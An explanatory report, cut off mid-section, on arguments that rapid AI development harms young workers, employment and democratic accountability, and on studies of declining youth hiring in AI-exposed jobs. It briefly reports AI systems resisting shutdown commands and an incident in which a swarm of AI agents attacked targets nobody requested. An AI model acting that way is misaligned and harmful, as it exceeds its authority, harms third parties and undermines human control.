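# Does rushing toward superintelligence endanger young workers, jobs and democratic accountability?

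## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Many people think companies are developing artificial intelligence (AI) too quickly for the societies that have to live with the results. Some worry mostly about safety risks, such as cyberattacks or machines that escape human control. Others make a social argument. They say that AI takes away the jobs in which young people learn a trade, that it could later take away work in general, and that a handful of companies are making decisions that belong to the public. They usually want slower development, public control over its pace, or both.

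Calls to slow down date to at least 2023, when more than 1,000 AI experts, including Elon Musk, asked laboratories to pause for at least six months. US senator Bernie Sanders cites that letter in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* and complains that Congress has still taken no meaningful action. By the end of 2026, the argument had reached the Senate floor, and the head of a leading AI company had accepted part of it.

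### What the words mean

Definitions of superintelligence differ. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, uses the word for AI systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban the technology would also cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", according to the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A model could resist a shutdown command long before it outperformed everyone at nearly everything, so the bill comes much closer to covering existing AI than the open letter does.

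Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The term does not imply superintelligence, since it also applied to the leading models of 2023, which were far weaker than the present ones.

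Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use after it is invented, can be slow. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of electric power in factories. Owners first tried putting electric generators where the steam engines had stood, which did not work. It took 40 years to learn that electricity could go wherever a factory needed it, and to rearrange buildings, training and hiring to suit.

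Displacement is the loss of paid work to machines. Dismissals are the visible form, but a firm that dismisses nobody also displaces workers if it stops taking on trainees, and this doesn't show up in layoff counts.

Democratic accountability is the ability of citizens to learn what people in power do, question it, and change or remove them. Voters can remove a government, but they cannot vote out an AI company's board and have to rely on laws, regulators and courts to hold it to account.

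### How capable AI is in December 2026

Frontier models now work as agents: a person sets a goal, and the model plans the steps, writes and runs code, and uses other software. Programmers adopted these agents early and quickly. Progress has also sped up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates the change to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. No existing model meets the open letter's definition of superintelligence.

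### The argument in six steps

People who make the social argument rarely set it out in order. Put together from their speeches and essays, it runs as follows.

1. AI capability is rising very fast.
2. The first costs fall on people who are starting work.
3. Broad job loss could outrun the institutions that cushion it, such as schools, unemployment insurance and the tax system.
4. A few companies set the pace.
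5. People who lose economic weight also lose political weight.
6. So society should slow the pace or bring it under public control.

Claims 1, 2 and 4, about rising capability, beginners and the few companies, concern AI as it is now, so present-day data can support or refute them. Few dispute the basic fact behind claim 4, that a handful of laboratories in the United States and China dominate AI development. Fortune (2026) noted this in a profile of Amodei, who is uneasy that this power arose "almost overnight, almost by accident".

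It is less clear whether broad job loss (3) depends on superintelligence. AI well short of superintelligence could put a great many people out of work if it spread fast enough. But displaced workers eventually found other jobs after past upheavals, and anyone who thinks they won't this time has to assume that AI will be able to do the new jobs too, which would make it close to superintelligent.

The link between economic and political weight (5) depends on the same prediction. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a typical version in which companies run millions of superintelligent systems, these displace human workers, and the great majority of people end up with much less economic and political power. In his January essay, Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that without this need, people lose their leverage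 over those who govern. He worries the process is already starting, but the signs he points to, very large fortunes and the closeness of technology companies to the US government, could both exist without anyone having lost a job to AI.

The conclusion (6) is a recommendation, so facts alone cannot establish it. Someone who accepts every earlier step may still think that a delay would fail, or that taxes and retraining would do more good. The conclusion also combines two demands, either of which could be met without the other. A company could slow down voluntarily without consulting anyone, or a government could take control of AI and then speed up its development.

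The argument makes separate claims about young workers, jobs and accountability, and each could be right even if the others are wrong. If AI had nothing to do with recent graduates' troubles, a few companies would still be setting the pace of a very consequential technology. If beginners are losing ground, that does not show that experienced workers will be next, since a technology can replace junior workers while making senior ones more valuable. One version of the accountability claim requires only the view that decisions of this size should not be private, whether or not jobs are lost.

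### Who holds which version

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, makes the broadest case, covering nearly every step of the argument in a speech to the Senate on 25 February 2026, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026). To show how fast AI is advancing, he cited the research group METR, which found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. For job loss he relied largely on the industry's own leaders, including Musk, who had said that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and on a report he had released, which estimated that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over a decade. He asked what good it is to tell a truck driver who loses a job to take up programming if the programming job is gone too. He said he knew of nobody in Congress who was discussing this seriously, and announced a bill to halt new AI data centres,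 the large computing sites AI depends on, to "give democracy a chance to catch up".

The evidence in that speech is very uneven. One figure about jobs was measured. Stanford researchers had found a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those where current AI can do much of the work. (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who wrote the study, put the gap at 19% in August 2026.) Most of the rest was forecasts, many from executives whose companies gain when investors believe in AI, and Sanders acknowledged that the executives might be exaggerating. He went almost directly from the Stanford figure to OpenAI's stated mission of building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and from there to mass unemployment. A study of young people in exposed jobs is evidence for the claim about beginners, but it can't establish the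 claim about everyone.

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the declaration has no legal force, because only the president can formally make one. Sanders still spoke of the possible loss of "many millions of jobs" and listed democracy, privacy and children's well-being among the things at risk, but his emphasis had moved. Curi (2026), who saw the prepared text, reported in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* that its main theme was human survival. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes Sanders granting that the experts' fears may prove misplaced and adding that he would "rather be safe than sorry". This argument from precaution works well for extinction, which nobody can undo, but less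 well for unemployment, where governments can act after the damage begins if they are quick enough.

Amodei's position is more unusual, because he runs one of the companies that set the pace of AI development and he changed his mind within the year. In January he accepted most of the argument's premises. He expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, thought slow diffusion would "merely buy us time", and called for progressive taxation to address the resulting inequality. But he rejected the conclusion, calling the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing almost as fast, and that if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He thought the pace could be moderated slightly at most, with export controls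 on computer chips to keep those states behind.

In September Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He mentions serious economic disruption only as one item in a list of risks, and he says that slowing down does not mean halting training or technical progress. He also says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate. His change of mind supports the case for slowing down, but it is not a claim that job losses have become worse or come sooner than he thought.

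The youth campaigners started earlier. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, now a nonprofit that works on AI policy, in July 2020 while still in high school. In May 2024 the group published a platform of demands, *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which described its generation's future as "more precarious now than ever before". In economic terms, precarity means insecure work and income that make it hard to plan a life, and a person can suffer from it without being unemployed. The campaigners wrote that students cannot be sure the jobs they hope for will still exist when they finish their studies. They conceded that AI might create jobs in the long run, and accordingly made demands milder than a ban: public research money for AI that supports workers, a global fund for retraining, a readiness to consider a basic income, and an international authority to set safety standards.

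In 2024 this was mostly a forecast, but by 2026 Revanur was describing it as already happening. Looking for an entry-level job "is like throwing darts to begin with", she says in CNBC's *Why new grads are booing commencement speakers* (2026), an article about graduates who jeered when speakers praised AI. The article gives an unemployment rate of 5.6% for recent US graduates in March 2026, against 4.2% for all workers. These figures show that graduates face a hard market, but not how much of the hardship is due to AI. Daniel Zhao, chief economist of the jobs site Glassdoor, attributed young workers' unease partly to AI and partly to the economy. The complaint is also political. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Future According to Gen Z* (2026), which introduces an interview with Revanur and another campaigner, puts young people's fear of having no say in the future above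 their worries about job security.

The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence make the narrowest version of the argument. They ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported on the launch and the odd mix of signatories, who range from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 71,000 people have since signed.

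Work appears only in the preamble, where "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" comes first in a list of concerns that ends with extinction. The demand does not cover today's AI, so one can sign without believing that AI has taken a job from any graduate. The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), presents the signatories as people who want controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The second condition gives the public a kind of veto, which neither of Amodei's essays offers, but the text leaves open who would measure public buy-in, or how.

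### The main replies

Critics of the argument answer in three ways. Some say that economies adjust. Narayanan expects jobs to change radically, but he thinks reorganising work around AI will take decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He also points to trades that grew after machines took over some of their tasks, because the work became cheaper and demand for it rose. If he is right, schools and governments have time to respond. This is less of an answer for people looking for their first job during the adjustment.

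Others say the danger is not near. Experts disagree about when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. Narayanan goes further and argues that no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for instance, still needs clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years. He makes an exception for a sharp break with the past, which recursive self-improvement might bring. He and Amodei disagree about that process, which Amodei thinks has started. Narayanan takes it seriously but denies that it would automatically lead to superintelligence, or that superintelligence would automatically end human jobs.

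The remaining reply is that delay would also harm people. This can be true even if every earlier step of the argument is correct, because it concerns only the effects of slowing down. Amodei, who now wants a slower pace, also makes this objection with some force. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented, and most of those who died would not be the people whose jobs the delay would protect.

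## Are young workers already losing ground because of AI?

Young Americans have lost ground since late 2022 in jobs where AI can do much of the work. Several independent data sets show this, and in most of them the decline comes from employers hiring fewer beginners, while dismissals have played little part. AI is probably one of the causes, but nobody has yet measured how much of the decline it accounts for. Other forces affected the same jobs in the same years, and some of the decline began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

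Unemployment among new graduates rose by 1.6 percentage points in the three years to early 2026, according to SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, but the cause could be a weak economy rather than AI. So economists check whether young people have fared worse in jobs that AI can do than in jobs it can't.

### How exposure scores work

Most of these studies start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Researchers use a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to rate how far AI could do or speed up each task, then average the ratings into an exposure score for the occupation. The most widely used scores, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), are based on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.

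In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) split 19,281 tasks into 99,157 smaller pieces and had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate each piece. The ratings give three numbers for each task: the percentage of working time AI could save (A), the percentage of the task AI could finish alone (B), and the percentage on which people keep an advantage, for example because someone must be physically present or hold legal authority (C). The task's score is (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3. If AI could save 60% of the time on a task and finish 30% of it alone, and people kept an advantage on 40%, the score would be (60 + 30 + 60) / 3 = 50.

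Dominski and colleagues repeat the rating for four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to the agents of 2026. The average occupation's score rises from about 12 to 45. The score for computer programmers rises the most, by 65 points, but the score for medical transcriptionists, who earn about $14 an hour, rises by 58. Scores for dishwashers and roofers rise by 9 or 10.

A score like this measures what AI could do, and firms may not use it that way. Dominski and colleagues compared scores with workers' survey reports of whether they use AI and found correlations of about 0.7, so exposure explains roughly half of the variation in use. A bigger problem is that exposed jobs also tend to employ more educated workers. In the quarter of jobs where exposure rose most, 63% of workers have a bachelor's degree, compared with 11% in the quarter where it rose least. Anything else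 that hurts educated office workers can therefore look like an effect of AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) makes a similar point about recessions and booms, which also affect exposed jobs differently from others.

### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with more than 26 million workers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into fifths by the Eloundou scores and track how many people of each age work in them. Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies, and the most exposed fifth held 38% of the sample's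 jobs in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard.

The August 2026 revision reports six facts:

1. The records show no economy-wide job loss from AI. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, against 6% in the whole sample.
2. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs have fallen 19% behind people of the same age in other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
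3. The gap has widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
4. It comes from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs now leave or lose them less often than in 2022, and departures fell at least as much there as in the least exposed jobs.
5. The losses fall mainly on occupations where people use AI to do tasks in a worker's place. Where AI mostly helps workers, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff.
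6. Base pay has hardly reacted. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, however, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The economists used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do, which distinguish use that automates work from use that complements it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in automating use is associated with roughly 10% lower employment growth. The link weakens steadily with age and is close to zero for people over 50. Complementary use has no significant link with young people's employment.

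Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Since 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, their employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Someone who becomes a home health aide because nobody is hiring customer service staff lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in others, which widens the gap even though that person has a job. The exposed occupations accounted for 57% of young people's jobs in 2022, so their decline reduced the age group's employment by about 6%, and growth in other jobs made up for most of that. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds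 fell by 1.9%. That is still a poor result, because employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11% in the same firms.

The losses also vary by occupation and sex. Young software developers and customer service representatives have lost many jobs, while the youngest home health aides have gained more jobs than older ones. Young women have done worse than young men, mainly because more of them work in occupations exposed to AI.

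### Why earlier versions said 13% and 16%

The three figures the study has reported since 2025 (13%, then 16%, then 19%) aren't all comparable, so they don't show that the effect has grown by half in a year. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported the 16% in November 2025. Both that figure and the earlier 13% came from regressions that adjusted for shocks to each firm by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm. This keeps a troubled company that stops hiring everyone from counting as evidence about AI.

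The 19% figure is a ratio without that adjustment. Calculated the same way, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by about a quarter.

Meanwhile the adjusted estimates have become less certain. The economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. One regression in the August 2025 release put the decline for the most exposed fifth at about 11%. With the new data and the same rules for choosing firms, the estimate is about 5% and not statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%. With looser rules, both estimates are statistically significant, at about 7% and 11%. So the raw gap has grown, but the evidence that it exists within individual firms depends more than before on technical choices.

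It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the country, since the sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth in the ADP records, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a difference that could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both put the gap above 20 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this. The direction of the finding looks sound, but the 19% is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

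In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings descriptive patterns and write that the data alone cannot establish how much of the gap generative AI caused.

### Whether other data agree

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds a similar pattern in administrative data that link workers to employers. The data don't show occupations, so the paper compares industries within states by their exposure to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of these industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed ones. Most of the loss came from an immediate drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employers were replacing departing workers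 in a smaller workforce.

Dominski and colleagues reach a similar result with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023. For each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure (about 12 points, roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computing job), the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%. Comparisons ending in 2025 show a 3 to 5% decline, so this decline has grown too. The same test finds no such decline from 2017 to 2022.

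In their results, the decline falls mainly on young people without a degree in office and customer service work, rather than on the graduates and programmers who have been the focus of public concern. Technical occupations contribute little to the decline. Unemployment didn't rise among young people who had worked in the affected occupations, which suggests that fewer young people are entering them. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions in the same occupations.

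These studies all infer AI's influence from the kind of job or industry, while Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, look at which firms have adopted it. They use LinkedIn résumés and job postings covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, and count a firm as an adopter once it advertises for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, fewer than 4% of the firms had done so, but they employed about 16% of the workers.

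From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms. It began to fall in early 2023 and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing. Comparing juniors with seniors within each firm also gives a drop of about 9%, so general cutbacks at adopters can't be the whole explanation. Reduced hiring again accounted for most of the decline, and adopters increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior staff.

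This is some of the strongest evidence that AI plays a part, but firms chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may differ from other firms in ways the data don't capture. Beginners whom the adopters turned away may also have found work elsewhere, so the 9% figure can't be applied to the whole economy.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official registers. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. According to the research summary *Empirical Economics of AI*, their results for 2023 and 2024 rule out effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. Young Danes did lose jobs in exposed occupations, but AI adoption didn't explain the losses. Frank, Javadian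 Sabet and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that a second round of data still shows no effect on earnings, even though nearly everyone in workplaces that support chatbots now uses them. Dominski and colleagues list three more studies of Nordic administrative data that find little effect on young workers.

The Danish results are a reason not to assume that AI caused a decline in exposed jobs. They are less informative about the latest American data, because earnings and hours describe people who have jobs, while the American losses come largely from people not being hired. The American gap has also kept widening since the first Danish data ended.

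Other evidence is thinner. Dominski and colleagues report that Klein Teeselink (2025), using British résumés and job postings, found a sizeable fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, compared US unemployment in the most exposed quarter of jobs with that in jobs with no exposure. According to the blog debugndiscover, the gap had grown by only 0.20 percentage points since ChatGPT's release, which is not statistically significant. *AI Slows Youth Hiring Without Increasing Overall Unemployment* (2026), another summary of their work, reports that they did find slower hiring of young people. The two results are compatible because people who never entered an occupation usually aren't counted among its unemployed.

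In Canada, employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of jobs' exposure to AI, but more slowly for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The Statistics Canada study behind those figures, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), says that some of the trends began before generative AI and that trade tensions or rapid demographic change could explain others. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring. In France, Treasury economists at DG Trésor see an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but say that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect.

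International organisations are more sceptical, judging by the reports that Catrinescu (2026) collects in *The Capability Transfer*. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concludes that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that only 6.1% of youth employment worldwide is in occupations highly susceptible to disruption by AI. Particular industries could still be in real trouble. Youth employment in information and communication technology fell by 18.6% in the euro area between early 2023 and early 2026, although the European Central Bank says existing evidence isn't enough to blame AI or remote work specifically.

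### The decline that began before ChatGPT

The timing of the decline casts doubt on AI as the cause. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) analysed 238 million US job postings and found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who are economists at Google, which sells AI, also point out that firms would have had to react very quickly for AI to explain the fall in young workers' employment. Nearly half of the drop among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't offer a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for companies until that August, and at the end of the year fewer than 10% of large US businesses even planned to use AI in production within six months.

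Frank and colleagues found the same early start in unemployment insurance records. The risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT appeared, when an AI effect should have pushed it higher. They also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that, before ChatGPT's release, graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had. These graduates also entered well-paid jobs in general at lower rates, so the problem wasn't limited to work that AI can do.

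Unemployment insurance records, however, measure this group poorly because they count people who lost a job and can claim benefits, so they miss most beginners who can't find a first job. The LinkedIn data cover only graduates and stop in December 2024, before the gap most recently widened.

The Stanford economists concede in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that other factors probably explain at least some of the losses before 2024. Once they adjust for shocks to each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. This timing makes AI a more plausible cause, since firms had usable tools by then. There may have been two declines, one starting in 2022 for other reasons and a later one more likely to be due to AI.

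Hosseini and Lichtinger offer another explanation for the early drop at firms that adopted AI. These firms may have stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon. If they overestimated AI, the jobs could return. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans.

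### Interest rates

In March 2022, just as vacancies in AI-exposed occupations started to fall, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and it went on to raise them faster than at any time in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that these increases caused most of the fall in vacancies. Information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations but under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

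They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for one year it hires nobody and dismisses nobody. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. In the postings they studied, vacancies for junior and senior staff fell roughly in parallel, which is what one would expect from a general freeze but not if AI hit beginners first. Postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, though, since employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

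Frank and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation. In their statistical model, ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large effect on unemployment in jobs exposed to AI until they included interest rates, when the effect disappeared.

Other tests suggest a smaller role for interest rates. Tucker estimates that rate shocks explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses to mid-2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors at adopting firms react more strongly to interest rates than juniors elsewhere. The Stanford economists adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to rates, and the gap barely changed, as this table shows. It measures how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

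| Adjustment | Shortfall, in percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Yes |
| Remote work offered in job postings | 15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | Barely |
| All three together | 8.0 | No |

The interest-rate row is weaker evidence than it looks. Its measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, such as construction, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

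The timing is a better argument against interest rates as the cause. Rates peaked and then fell, but the gap kept growing. The ageing effect can't explain that continued growth either, because anyone who was 22 in the spring of 2022 had left the age group by June 2026. A hiring freeze in 2022 explains the shortage of young workers in 2023 and 2024, but hiring must have stayed weak for there to be a shortage now.

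Hiring has stayed weak across much of the economy. Rodgers and Kassens, in work reported by Higher Ed Dive, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which companies keep their staff but take on few new people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. They still attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. A general shortage of openings explains why young people as a whole are struggling, but not why they have done so much worse in jobs exposed to AI.

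### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. In 2022, a change in US tax law began requiring firms to spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years. Frank and colleagues mention both as possible causes, though they know of no study that has measured the tax change's effect on jobs.

In the payroll records, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the boom, then fell about 30 points from its mid-2020 peak. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall, by November 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 came later and took relative employment well below its level in 2018 and 2019. The end of the boom therefore explains the early decline much better than the later one, unless firms have cut far more than they had added.

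The pattern also extends beyond technology. It hardly changes when the Stanford economists exclude computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms.

### Education

Of the rival explanations for the Stanford result, education shrinks it the most. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree cuts the shortfall from about 18 points to 9. Whether to make this adjustment depends on why new graduates are struggling. If the cause is something other than AI, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic, then 9 is the better estimate. But AI is good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, and if that is why graduates are struggling, the adjustment removes part of the AI effect it was meant to isolate.

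Poorer schooling can't be the whole explanation, because the decline doesn't seem limited to graduates. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has also fallen in those most exposed to AI and risen in those least exposed. Dominski and colleagues adjust for education in each occupation and still find a decline, mostly among people without degrees.

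Frank and colleagues report that graduates whose courses covered more of the skills AI can imitate found jobs slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, and earned slightly more when they entered occupations highly exposed to AI. We would expect the opposite if AI had made those skills worthless. But students chose their own courses, so the differences may reflect who took those courses rather than the skills they taught.

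### Remote work

Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home. Beginners learn partly by working beside experienced colleagues, so firms with remote staff may have less reason to hire them. Economists at the New York Fed, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, calculate that remote work can explain 64% of the increase in unemployment among young college graduates. That figure concerns graduates' unemployment, so it can't be added to or subtracted from estimates of employment in exposed jobs.

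Two sets of data give conflicting results on whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online profiles and job postings and found that the link weakens greatly once they account for remote work. When the Stanford economists applied the same method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires, but remote work no longer did. Dominski and colleagues' results fall between these two. The decline they found remains almost intact when they hold constant the change in remote work since 2023, but shrinks by up to half when they also hold constant how common remote work was to begin with.

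The payroll records also show slower growth in more exposed occupations among jobs that people can't do from home, which is hard to explain by remote work. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the losses so closely follow the use of AI to automate tasks. The effects of remote work and AI may be hard to separate even in principle, because earlier research suggests that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

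### What data would separate the causes

Researchers mostly lack records that show both who works at a firm and what its staff use AI for. Frank and colleagues say that separating AI's effects from those of a weak graduate job market will require linked data on workers, firms and actual AI adoption. The Stanford economists can't yet link ADP's records to firms' AI use because the records hide firms' names. They compared states instead, and found the steepest losses for young workers in AI-exposed jobs where people use Claude most. They would also like frequent records of every job in the country, with age and occupation, to see whether young people missing from one set of firms have found work in another.

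Even with perfect records, it would be hard to isolate AI's effect because firms decide when to adopt it. A company might buy AI because business is booming, or because it has already decided to cut staff. The cleanest evidence would come from firms that got access to AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. If AI is responsible for young workers' losses, junior hiring should fall after firms get access, and most for the tasks they hand over to AI. If the hiring slump is responsible, the timing of access shouldn't matter, and young people's employment in exposed jobs should recover when employers start hiring again.

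## Why would beginners be hit first, and how long does a bad start last?

However much AI has contributed to young workers' recent losses, there are good reasons to expect it to affect beginners first. Beginners mostly do tasks that someone can describe in writing and check afterwards, and AI does such tasks well. They also learn their trade by doing this work, so an employer that hands it to AI saves money now but trains fewer experts for later. People who started work in past recessions typically earned less for ten years or more and were more likely to die in middle age. Recessions are an imperfect guide to AI because they end and affect most fields at once.

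### Why experience is harder to replace

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, often beside experienced people, and even those who have it struggle to put it into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) gives the example of investment banking. Filling in a financial model and checking a deal's documents are largely standard procedures, but choosing the right model or noticing a problem the procedures would miss takes judgement.

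The argument that AI favours experience has four steps:

1. New workers bring mostly codified knowledge, so employers give them well-defined tasks that a senior colleague can check.
2. Language models learn from written material, so they have much of the same knowledge and can do many of the same tasks.
3. A senior worker who used to pass these tasks to a junior can pass them to AI.
4. Someone still has to decide what needs doing and whether the result is right. People with the experience to do this can now get more done.

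Economists call this seniority-biased technological change, meaning technology that replaces junior workers while making senior workers more valuable. The American payroll records fit that description. Catrinescu reports that the Stanford economists found young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge taught in schools and textbooks, while experienced workers gained in occupations learned through practice and mentoring.

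AI can make beginners more productive and still reduce the number that firms hire. In experiments, it often helps beginners most. Studies cited by Catrinescu found that it raised the output of the least experienced customer-support agents by 34%, compared with 14% for agents on average, and that weaker consultants gained 43%, compared with 17% for stronger ones. But a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer beginners if each of them can do more.

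Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested whether employers' choices depend on the tasks. Between June and August 2026, they surveyed managers, mostly chief executives and other senior decision-makers, at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined their firm had a lasting need for extra capacity. Half read that the work consisted of standardised entry-level tasks, and the other half read that it was entry-level work requiring judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. All then rated how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

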